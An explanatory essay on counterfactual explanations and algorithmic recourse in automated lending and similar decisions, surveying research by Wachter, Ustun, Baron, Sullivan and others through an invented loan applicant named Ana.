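# Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse as Substitutes for Understanding

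## What counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse are

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the facts recorded about a person would have had to differ for an automated system to reach another decision. Algorithmic recourse means either advice on what a person can do to get a better decision in future or the person's ability to get one by such actions. Both ideas belong to explainable AI, which is research on making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers took them up widely after *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations that organisations could give people without disclosing how their models work. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income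 of £45,000 would have secured it.

### From recorded facts to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe on the day of the application. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes how the lender decides. It collects features, which are recorded facts about the applicant, such as salary, that tend to accompany repayment. A model fitted to past cases uses these features to estimate the probability of repayment. The lender approves the application (decision 1) if the estimate exceeds a threshold, p̂(x̃) > τ, and refuses it (decision 0) otherwise. Here p̂ is the estimate of the true probability, x̃ is the set of feature values the lender has on file, and τ is the threshold.

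The estimate or the file may be wrong. Even if both are perfect, some people below the threshold would have repaid. The decision-maker, meaning the organisation that uses the model and answers for its decisions, chooses how many such mistakes to accept. Freiesleben and colleagues regard that choice as an ethical one. The affected person, about whom the system decides, normally has no part in it.

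Ana is an invented applicant, and her bank uses an invented model far simpler than a real one:

score = 2 × income (in units of £10,000) + 3 × years in current job − 4 × open debts

The bank approves anyone who scores 10 or more. Ana earns £30,000, has been in her job for two years and has one open debt on record. Her income and her job add 6 points each and the debt subtracts 4, so she scores 8 and the bank refuses her.

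Anyone who saw this formula could follow it, but real credit scores are harder to understand. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) describe how lenders can now use behavioural data, transactions and digital traces, and how a score may depend on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables. They add that the bank, too, may struggle to tell whether a particular score is wrong and should be overridden.

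*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46% of firms that used or planned to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technologies, while 34% reported a complete one. The main reason for partial understanding was the use of models bought from outside suppliers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that, in the survey's 2026 edition, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. These figures are self-reported and cover every use of AI in finance, so they are only indirect evidence of how well lenders understand their credit models.

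### One refusal, many counterfactuals

Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret but is willing to tell Ana what would have changed the outcome. It could give her at least three true answers.

| | Income | Years in job | Open debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as recorded | £30,000 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Refused |
| With £10,000 more income | £40,000 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Approved |
| With one more year in the job | £30,000 | 3 | 1 | 11 | Approved |
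| With no debt | £30,000 | 2 | 0 | 12 | Approved |

Each of the last three rows yields a counterfactual explanation as Wachter and colleagues define the term: the score was what it was because certain variables had certain values, and it would have been different if those values had been different and all others had stayed constant. Because the other variables stay constant, the person in the second row earns £40,000 but is otherwise identical to Ana, with the same two years in the same job.

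Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, defines the idea mathematically. Let h be the model together with its threshold, so that h(x) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let x be the person's actual profile. A counterfactual instance is any profile x′ for which h(x′) ≠ h(x). Ana's profile is (3, 2, 1), and the table gives three counterfactual instances, (4, 2, 1), (3, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 0), but there are others. If the bank counts part-years, £5,000 more income and four more months in the job would also get her approved, with a score of exactly 10. So would many stranger combinations, such as £10,000 less income and two more years in the job, which would give her a score of 12.

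The usual choice among them is the nearest, the x′ that minimises some cost function or distance from x. Which one is nearest depends on the measure, as Ana's case shows. Each row of the table changes one feature by one of the formula's units, so the three tie whether we count the features changed or measure in those units. A common remedy is to divide each change by the feature's range among all applicants. If incomes span £100,000, job tenure 20 years and the number of debts five, the extra year is the smallest change (0.05, against 0.1 for income and 0.2 for the debt). If tenure spans only five years, the extra income is the smallest instead, although nothing about Ana or the model has changed.

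Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a fictional loan case in which the choice of measure has more serious consequences. They rank the same five counterfactuals for a rejected woman by two standard measures. The best by number of features changed has her earning €3,000 more and being a man. The best by distance on rescaled features has her earning €1,000 more, being a year older and having a permanent job, with her gender unchanged. Both are true of the model, but she would learn only from the first that gender affects the outcome.

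Researchers call this abundance the Rashomon effect, and they disagree on whether it is a defect. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) treats it as manageable, because one can fix an order of preference in advance and show only the first explanation, though somebody still has to choose the order. Wachter and colleagues thought several diverse counterfactuals would often be more helpful than the nearest one.

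One advantage of a counterfactual over the explanations that financial firms more commonly use is that it shows what would have changed the decision. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the most popular method, at 72%, was feature importance, which ranks inputs by how much they contribute to a prediction. For Ana, it would give income +6, job +6 and debt −4. This accounts for her 8 points but leaves out the threshold of 10, so she could not work out from it what would have got her the loan. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes feature importance as explaining a score and a counterfactual as explaining a decision.

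### From counterfactual to advice, and from advice to reasons

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two questions that people tend to have when they are denied a loan: why was I rejected, and what can I do to get the loan in future? A counterfactual addresses the first by describing a profile that would have been approved. Recourse addresses the second, so it has to specify actions the applicant can take.

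Beretta gives the example of a student who answers five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and fails. The student would have scored seven and passed with answer A to question 3 and answer B to question 6, but knowing this is useless for next week's resit, for which the sensible advice is to revise derivatives and integrals. Ana's third counterfactual is easier to act on (repay the debt, wait for the record to change, apply again), but it is still a different kind of statement from the advice. It describes an application she did not make, whereas the advice concerns a future application and assumes that the bank will still be using the same formula.

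To produce a counterfactual, the bank needs to know only how its model turns inputs into outputs. To recommend an action, according to the survey, it also needs a causal model, a description of which other features change when an action changes one of them. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write that people learn from counterfactuals where they need to get to but not how to get there. Most of the fifty-odd technical papers in the survey nevertheless computed counterfactuals rather than recommendations.

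Definitions of recourse vary accordingly. One definition in the survey is a set of changes a person can undertake. Another is a person's *ability* to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model, which someone might have without receiving any advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) traces how the requirements have grown stricter, from naming what would need to change, to naming only actionable features (those the person can change by their own action), to finding routes that are achievable in practice. Ana's debts are actionable, but her date of birth would not be if the bank used it.

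A reason, in the sense used here, is a consideration that someone offers to justify a decision and that others can dispute as false, irrelevant or outweighed. Counterfactuals and advice are not reasons in this sense. Suppose the bank told Ana that people with open debts default more often and that it lends only where repayment is likely. She could reply that the debt is not hers, that an unpaid phone bill has no bearing on a loan of this size, or that ten years without a missed payment ought to count for more. None of these replies would make the counterfactual about the debt false, because it describes the formula, which gives 12 for a profile without debts whether or not it makes sense to count debts.

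The word "because" can make a statement about a model's output sound like a reason for the decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) contrasts counterfactuals with explanations of the form "Alice is not eligible because her annual income is $20,000". In ordinary conversation, such a sentence might give a reason. As an account of a model's output, it identifies an input that produced the result but doesn't show whether that input should have counted.

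### What an explanation is for

Whether this is enough for Ana depends on why she wants an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes: justifying the use of a model, changing a future decision, and reversing a past one.

Justification concerns everyone the bank will score. The relevant evidence is whether the scores have predicted repayment on cases the developers did not use for fitting, and whether they have done so equally well for different groups of applicants. Justification also raises moral questions, such as whether it is legitimate to count years in a job. Experts have to do most of this assessment, and the developers and the decision-maker bear the burden of proof. Ana's own refusal has little bearing on whether the model is justified, since a justified model can still be wrong about her.

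Recourse aims to change a future decision. Huang and Grote describe a cooperative setting in which the affected person assumes that the refusal was justified and that the advice is faithful to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues state the assumption more precisely, saying that in recourse Ana accepts that she would probably not have repaid the loan and looks for steps that will both make her likely to repay and change the bank's decision.

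Contestation is a demand that the decision-maker review or reverse a past decision because it was wrong. It starts from the opposite belief, that Ana would have repaid or that the bank had no right to decide as it did. The setting is now adversarial, because Ana has to find the error and the bank may have an interest in her not finding it. If, for instance, she cleared the debt a year ago and the bank's file is out of date, she has already followed the advice to repay it. Her score should have been 12, and she needs the bank to correct the file and rerun her application.

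Wachter and colleagues drew up a different list in 2017. They too included contesting a decision and changing the next one, but their third aim was to help the person understand why the decision was made. Whether advice on what to change can substitute for that understanding depends on how the third aim relates to the other two. If understanding matters only as a means to them, people can do without it when the advice achieves both. The advice is not a substitute if people have a further claim to know why, or if they cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

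Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual can serve all three of their aims without anyone explaining the model's internal logic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano made the philosophical case for recourse in 2020, arguing that people can plan their lives only if they can find dependable ways to reverse unfavourable decisions. Kate Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation because people need to be able to advocate for themselves in an informed way, and contesting decisions is central to that. A group of institutional critics doubts that explanations to individuals are worth providing, or that laypeople could use them. Some of these critics would have independent bodies establish that models are safe, as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote, whose position is in between, think a single counterfactual chosen by the decision-maker is a poor basis for contesting a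 decision, but that it could become a better one if people could ask the model a limited number of what-if questions themselves, with a case worker helping them choose the questions.

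## The case that a counterfactual is enough without opening the model

Much of the early debate about a right to explanation assumed that explaining an automated decision means conveying the algorithm's logic. Wachter and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen. Leading neural networks already had more than ten million parameters, and people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so it was unclear whether a layperson could understand any faithful account of the logic. Companies also had reasons to withhold such an account, since it could expose trade secrets or other people's data and help applicants manipulate the system. As Wachter and colleagues read European data-protection law, it did not require companies to provide one.

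Wachter and colleagues proposed to judge an explanation by what it helps the affected person do. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that they would have got the loan with £45,000. This one sentence might serve all three of their aims. The applicant learns that the decision depended on income. If the bank has recorded the wrong salary, the applicant knows which record to dispute, and might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of items. The figure of £45,000 also gives some idea of whether to reapply after a pay rise. Wachter and colleagues accept that an applicant may also want to know why income counts, but argue that nobody needs to know this to contest a decision based on income.

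They wanted organisations to give counterfactuals to anyone who asked, whether or not the decision was favourable and whether or not a human had taken part. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* traces the basic idea to a slightly earlier article, from 2014, by Martens and Provost, who explained how a program had classified a document by finding the content whose absence would have changed the result. Even critics such as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) acknowledge, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, that counterfactual explanations don't limit a model's complexity or require its disclosure, though they consider the explanations far more subjective than they appear.

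### The argument from the theory of knowledge

Wachter and colleagues turned to philosophy to argue that a counterfactual counts as an explanation. On a traditional account, a person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it and they have good justification for believing it. Some philosophers add a condition called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false. This rules out beliefs that are true by luck. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock does not know the time, because they would have believed the same thing an hour later.

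Wachter and colleagues take the condition "if p were false, S would not believe p" and replace the first p with q, so that it reads "if q were false, S would not believe p." Here q is some other fact, which they count as an explanation of S's belief because S holds the belief only while q is true. In Ana's case, S is the bank's model, p is the proposition that she falls short of the standard for a loan, and q could be that she has an open debt. If she had no open debt, the model would no longer classify her as falling short.

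The original condition ties a belief to the truth of the thing believed, whereas the new one ties it only to whatever the belief depends on. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements describe S's beliefs, which need not match reality, and give the example of someone who considers a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The statements therefore require no knowledge of how q and p are related in the world. For the same reason, the argument can establish only that the debt explains Ana's refusal in the sense in which the star sign explains the misplaced trust.

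### How the search works

Philosophers often assess a statement beginning "if q were false" by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which q is false. Wachter and colleagues replace likeness between worlds with distance between profiles, which a computer can minimise. Their counterfactual x′ is the solution to:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

As before, x is the actual profile and x′ is an alternative. The model's output for the alternative is f(x′), and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term is zero when these two outputs are equal and grows with the difference between them. The function d measures the distance between the two profiles, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to that distance.

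Training a model adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit known cases, whereas the search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. The search begins with a low λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Because it can settle on a solution that is better only than its near neighbours, Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result. The other solutions can serve as alternative counterfactuals. Any standard method that can train the model seemed to work equally well for the search, so a lender that can build a neural network already has the tools to find counterfactuals.

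Suppose Ana's bank looks for counterfactuals that leave her debt unchanged. She has 8 points and needs 10. If a is additional income in units of £10,000 and b is additional years in the job, the search minimises λ(2a + 3b − 2)² + d, where d is the sum of the two changes, |a| + |b|. With λ = 1, the best solution is a little over seven more months in the job and no more income, which gives a score of 9.83. With λ = 10, the score is 9.98. As λ rises further, the score approaches 10 and the extra time approaches eight months. The bank would still refuse someone with 9.98, so it would have to aim slightly above its threshold.

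The sum of absolute changes is known as the L1 or Manhattan distance. The more familiar Euclidean distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If Ana's bank used L2, the nearest profile with 10 points would have both about £3,100 more income and five and a half more months in the job. L2 is smaller when a change is spread over several features. Two changes of half a unit give a distance of 0.71, whereas a single change of one unit gives 1. Under L1 both give 1. Because spreading the change doesn't reduce the L1 distance, the search concentrates on the feature that adds the most points per unit of distance, which for Ana is time in the job. This is why L1 tends to produce explanations that mention only one or two features.

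To put features on a common scale, Wachter and colleagues settled on a weighted version of L1, which divides each change by a measure of spread other than the range:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over all features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. Unlike the range, it hardly changes if a few applicants are millionaires.

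### The link to adversarial examples

Researchers trying to fool image classifiers had already developed fast ways to search for something very close to a counterfactual. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often barely visible to a person, that makes a model assign the image to a different class. One standard method looks for the smallest such change, which Wachter and colleagues describe as a counterfactual by a different name. They could borrow these techniques, but the similarity is awkward for their proposal because a photograph relabeled after a change nobody can see meets the definition of a counterfactual and explains nothing to the person looking at it.

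Wachter and colleagues point to two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. Adversarial methods usually make small changes to many variables, which a distance such as L1 discourages. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so they do not depict a possible world. Wachter and colleagues conclude that more research is needed before anyone can rely on counterfactuals for images and similarly complex data.

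Later work tried to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples more precisely. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in the meaning of what changes. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes them formally by their relation to the true answer and by how close they must stay to the original. An adversarial example has to make the model give a wrong answer, whereas a version of Ana without debts may really be a better risk, in which case approving her would be correct. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results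 can otherwise differ.

If Browne and Swift are right, the formula alone cannot guarantee an explanation. Ana's counterfactuals are informative because she knows what income, time in a job and debt are. If a lender scored hundreds of digital traces instead, the nearest profile might differ from hers only in a trace that means nothing to her.

### The law-school and diabetes examples

Wachter and colleagues first tried the method on records of American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. Even this model had 941 weights. A prediction of 0 meant an average result, and they asked what would have had to be different for each student to get a 0. Their 2017 draft shows the effect of the distance measure on a student with a prediction of −0.19:

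| | Race (coded 0 or 1) | Exam score | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student as recorded | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain Euclidean distance | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| The same, with race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Euclidean distance, each feature divided by its standard deviation | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

The first search gave race an impossible value, so the researchers ran it again with each permitted value and kept the nearer result. This raised the grade average to 4.4, above the usual American maximum of 4.0. Plain distance treats one grade point as equal to one exam point, although grades span a much narrower range. After the researchers rescaled the features, the search left the grades unchanged and raised the exam score by 2.5 points. A student who received the third row, from before the rescaling, would conclude that grades had held the prediction down, while one who received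 the fourth would blame the exam.

The version that Wachter and colleagues published in 2018 provides the best support in either example for using counterfactuals to contest decisions. It has five students, two of them recorded as black. One of the black students had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a prediction of −0.77. With rescaled features, the nearest profile with an average prediction was that of a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4. If race had made no difference to the prediction, a profile with the student's race unchanged would have been nearer. The counterfactual therefore shows that the model used race to this student's disadvantage, which the student could raise in a complaint.

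Race may have affected a decision even if the counterfactual does not mention it. In the draft, the counterfactuals for all four students left race unchanged once the features were on a common scale. But race was an input to the model, and the first search, which used unscaled features, had changed it for all four. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. Neither of their examples includes an error in the records or a disputed decision, so their case that counterfactuals help people contest decisions rests mostly on argument.

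The law-school example is even weaker at showing how to get a better result. Three of the four students in the draft had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe how to do worse. A student with a prediction of 0.26 would have needed an exam score of about 32 instead of 36 to get the target prediction of 0. No student was seeking that prediction, and none can act on a statement about race.

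For the second example, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to estimate the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, including age, number of pregnancies and body mass index. They used L1 distance, kept every value within its range in the training data, and asked what would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5. One woman would have needed an insulin level of 154.3 two hours into a test, and another would have needed 169.5. A third would have needed a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. With these changes, each woman would have scored 0.51.

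These results are short, as expected with L1 distance. Wachter and colleagues compare them with the warnings doctors give about a body mass index above 40, and point out that a counterfactual also takes the patient's other risk factors into account. But a patient can influence an insulin level only indirectly, and the counterfactual includes no method for doing so. The example shows that a computer can find a brief description of a profile with a different score, but not that the description helps anyone reach that score.

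### Doing without a causal model

Wachter and colleagues' definition keeps all other variables constant, although a pay rise that came with a new employer would reset Ana's years in the job. They acknowledge that such dependencies may make counterfactuals less useful as guides to future behaviour, but give two reasons for not requiring a causal model.

One reason a counterfactual may be enough is that it can help Ana find errors in her data. If the bank wrongly lists a debt, correcting the entry changes nothing else in her file, so it is reasonable to treat the features as independent. L1 distance is also suitable if errors in different entries are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones increasingly rare. The counterfactual with the smallest L1 distance then identifies the most likely set of errors that would have changed the decision,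 which gives Ana a sensible place to start checking. However, the weights would have to reflect how large errors tend to be, and the median absolute deviation measures how much people differ from one another, which may not match the size of the errors.

Their other reason is that an accurate model of how age, pregnancies and body mass index affect one another is difficult to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience. They grant that a doctor choosing a treatment might benefit from such a model, but they wanted to find out how far they could get with minimal assumptions.

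The argument about errors supports using counterfactuals only to check records. It doesn't justify the assumption of independence when someone takes a counterfactual as advice and tries to change their circumstances. For that use, the case for leaving out a causal model is that one is hard to build.

### Whether knowing what made the difference is understanding

The remaining aim is to help the person understand why the system reached its decision. The counterfactuals in the diabetes example look easy to follow, but Wachter and colleagues did not test them on readers. The counterfactuals also omit each woman's actual insulin level, so she would have to look it up to learn whether it should have been higher or lower. In their conclusion, Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where the rationale of a decision is important. That concession is hard to reconcile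 with the aim of helping people understand decisions, unless understanding a decision means only knowing which facts made the difference.

The philosopher Sam Baron argues in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023) that counterfactuals do provide some understanding in a stricter sense. He says philosophers generally agree that people understand why something happened only if they have a true belief about what caused it. But not every true counterfactual identifies a cause. If someone had not written the letter "a", they would not have written the word "party", but writing the letter does not cause the writing of the word. Baron therefore uses a definition from the work of Judea Pearl and James Woodward, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed.

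Counterfactuals about a model meet this definition. If the bank sets Ana's income to £40,000, leaves her other inputs alone and runs the model again, the decision changes, so her income was a cause of the refusal. Sometimes several inputs must change together. In Baron's example, the bank would have approved Sara if she had earned more and been married, and he treats income and marital status as parts of a single cause. He concludes that a counterfactual always conveys some information about what caused the output. This information is also unusually easy to check. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* points out that, unlike natural phenomena, a computer system lets us observe the counterfactual directly by changing the inputs.

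*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) draws on the philosophy of science to argue that a satisfactory explanation needs both counterfactual instances and a causal equation that supports them. Ana's case makes this plausible. If she knows only that £40,000 would have been enough, she cannot tell whether £35,000 and four more months in the job would also have been enough. With the bank's equation, she could work out that case and any other, but the proposal allows the bank to keep the equation private.

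A simplified equation may be a poor compromise for most loan applicants. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter) describes simplified models as a way to teach trained professionals to predict a complex system's decisions and recognise how it might fail, and most applicants have no such training.

Baron's defence is compatible with the demand for an equation because Baron claims only that a true belief about a cause is *necessary* for understanding, and notes that philosophers disagree on whether it is sufficient. Ana could learn from one counterfactual that her time in the job was a cause of the refusal. That may be all she wants to know if she intends to wait a year and reapply.

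A counterfactual may not be enough if Ana wants to contest the decision. A search for the nearest profile can omit features that would need a larger change to alter the outcome, so Ana might hear about her time in the job and never learn that her debt mattered. Baron gives the example of Alex, who suspects that a lender refused him because of his race. A dishonest lender could define distance so that any profile with a different race counts as further away than any profile with a different income or debt. Alex would then receive only true counterfactuals that don't mention race. Baron therefore argues that people need a complete list of causes to judge whether a decision is worth contesting.

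Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. The first would be a searchable database of every feature, and every combination of features, that caused the output. The second would contain a few feasible counterfactuals to guide action. Baron leaves open whether anyone could compute the complete list in practice. A model with six inputs has 63 combinations to test, and one with 30 has more than a billion, each with many possible values.

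The complete list would also weaken one of the original arguments for counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals were less likely than other explanations to reveal trade secrets or invite manipulation, but only if there was a reasonable limit on how many an organisation had to provide. For a simple model, that limit would have to be very low. If Ana guessed that her bank used a weighted sum, she could reconstruct its rule from three suitably chosen profiles that scored exactly 10.

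## The case for recourse as valuable in itself

Ana may just want the loan, whether or not a counterfactual counts as an explanation. Some researchers think the power to obtain a different decision is worth protecting even if she never understands the model. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as the ability to obtain a different decision by changing actionable features. Ana could know exactly how the model works and still lack recourse. If a bank published a simple formula that refused everyone over 50, a 60-year-old applicant would understand the refusal but could do nothing to change it.

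### Finding the cheapest permitted change

Ustun and colleagues look for an action a, which is a list of changes to a person's features, by solving this problem:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to h(x + a) = 1 and a ∈ A(x)

As before, x is Ana's profile and h is 1 for approval. The set A(x) contains the changes she can make from x. It excludes becoming younger, giving up a doctorate or going from five credit cards to half a card.

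For a linear model like the one Ana's bank uses, which adds up weighted features, this becomes an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature has a list of permitted steps, and each step has a variable that is 1 if the person takes it and 0 otherwise. A solver returns either the easiest combination of permitted steps that adds enough points or a proof that none exists, and in the experiments it took less than a tenth of a second. The search that Wachter and colleagues used could miss a solution, so failing to find one did not prove that none existed.

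Ana needs two more points. Suppose she could earn up to £5,000 more, in steps of £2,500, stay in her job for up to another year, in steps of four months, and repay her debt. If each £2,500 takes two units of effort, each four months takes one and the repayment takes five, the easiest action is to stay in her job for eight more months, which takes two units. The program can then exclude that answer and run again. The next two answers, which take five units each, are to repay the debt, or to earn £5,000 more and stay in her job for four more months. Ustun and colleagues call such a list a flipset.

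Now suppose the bank also takes 7 points off anyone who has ever defaulted, and Ana defaulted on a phone contract at 19. She starts with 1 point, and all the permitted changes together add 8. That leaves her one short of the 10 she needs, so she has no recourse. This result depends on the limits somebody set on her actions. If she could earn £10,000 more instead of £5,000, she would reach 10. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, so that nobody wrongly concludes that a person has no recourse. They rely on the cost function to expose absurd routes, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

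They found a real counterpart to Ana's old default when they trained nine models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They assumed customers could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. The models differed in the strength of a penalty for using more features, which had little effect on accuracy. With a weak penalty, everyone the model refused had some route to approval, but with stronger penalties some people had none. Among those who still had a route, the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles of the population, up from 20. The researchers traced the lack of routes to a feature that recorded whether a customer had *ever* defaulted. A developer could replace it with one for recent defaults.

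Another experiment, with data on 150,000 people, excluded those under 35 from the training data, because young adults often lack the credit history needed to appear in such data. The median young adult whom the resulting model refused would have had to move a feature by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 when the training data included young adults.

These experiments are good evidence that developers should check recourse separately, since neither testing accuracy nor publishing the formula would have revealed either problem. But they are simulations on past records, and nobody in them followed any advice. Ustun and colleagues' method can prove that a person has no recourse only if the model is linear. For other models, they suggest a linear approximation around the person's profile, which may find an action but cannot show that none exists.

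They propose making recourse a policy goal of its own, distinct from transparency and explanation. A regulator could require an audit of the population a model will score, or a flipset for everyone the model refuses. Under the second requirement, the first empty flipset would show that someone had no recourse. They state plainly that the actions in a flipset do not reflect the main reasons for a decision.

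### Planning a life

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, explain why recourse matters beyond any single decision. In their example, someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job and the job to support a family, so a refusal upsets the whole plan. People have little reason to make such plans unless they trust that they can put things right when a step fails. To show that many people have no margin for failure, they cite a Federal Reserve finding that 46% of American adults could not cover an emergency expense of $400 without borrowing or selling something, and a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs.

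Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow the idea of a modally robust good from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Such a good provides a benefit in a range of possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. An honest person, for instance, would tell you the truth even if they had more to gain by lying. Someone has recourse in this robust sense if they could get unfavourable decisions reversed in many different situations and know that they could. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add a second argument for readers who base ethics on dignity. On the Kantian view, dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, which recourse helps to protect.

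A flipset falls well short of this robust good. The advice to wait eight months helps Ana with one application to one bank, and is useless if she loses her job in the sixth month. Another decision-maker may want something incompatible. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who is advised by research universities to publish more and by small colleges to stop publishing and teach. They also want representatives to be able to act for people who cannot act for themselves, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer has refused to pay.

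Because people have to *know* that they can reverse a decision, the planning argument gives Ana a claim to be told what would change the outcome. It may give her a claim to more, since learning which possibilities are closed also helps people plan, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) point out in *Explanation Hacking*. They imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses mainly for being close to retirement. The bank could truthfully say that $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have been enough. The applicant might spend years trying to meet those targets when it would have been easier to find a lender that gives less weight to age.

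### Advice as a recommendation

*From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) uses similar cases to argue that recourse is a recommendation rather than a kind of explanation, and needs ethical standards suited to recommendations. "If you were younger, the loan would have been approved" explains a decision, but the applicant cannot act on it. If age mattered most, telling the applicant that less debt would have led to approval would give them something to do but mislead them about why they were refused.

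They take those standards from the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed. It assesses people's well-being by what they are really able to do and be. It calls activities and states such as cycling and being healthy "functionings". A person's capabilities are the functionings within their reach, including any they choose not to pursue. Equal resources do not guarantee equal capabilities, because disability, discrimination or even climate can affect what people can do with their resources. A recommendation provides recourse only if the person has a real opportunity to carry it out. A causal model may not show whether they do. For example, it might show that a woman could qualify by getting more education, even though she does not regard this as an option because her community disapproves.

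Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore want people to receive several recommendations that differ in the time and resources they require. Ana might prefer to repay the debt now if she has savings, and wait eight months if she has none. Only 16 of the 60 recourse algorithms in a survey they cite included any diversity requirement. They accept that a long list can overwhelm people, and suggest user studies to find a suitable length.

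Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are also wary of withholding difficult advice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano gave the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight, whose only route is risky surgery. Recommending the surgery could suggest that would-be pilots who decline it have only themselves to blame. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano proposed a limit on difficulty, above which the notice would still describe the easiest route but warn that it may be too burdensome. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien reply that systems often lack the information to determine what is too hard for someone, and that discouraging people may itself reduce their options. The practical difference is small, since both proposals can leave the choice to the applicant.

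Treating recourse as a recommendation weakens the case for using it as a substitute for understanding. If recourse is advice and not an explanation, even perfect recourse doesn't explain why the bank refused Ana. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien do not claim otherwise. They assume recourse is desirable, ask what would make it good, and deny that providing it frees designers from other ethical standards.

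### Who has to change

Recourse leaves it to the applicant to change, even when the decision-maker is at fault. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a case in which a fire spreads through a block of flats because the landlord broke safety rules by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it would distract them from the landlord's breach. Similarly, the 65-year-old who hears only about debt does not learn that the bank's use of age may be open to challenge.

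Venkatasubramanian and Alfano have a partial answer, because they count appeals against faulty data as recourse in a broad sense. Their sample notice describes a profile that would have succeeded, tells people whom to contact if they already fit it, and gives everyone else a deadline for making the changes. This would help Ana if she had already cleared her debt, but not the 65-year-old, whose record is accurate and who objects to the rule.

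Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would give people both advice and an account of the main factors in the decision. Huang and Grote likewise hold that recourse and contestation cannot replace each other. Features that a decision-maker has no right to use, such as race, tend to be hard for people to change, so a list of actionable changes will usually omit them.

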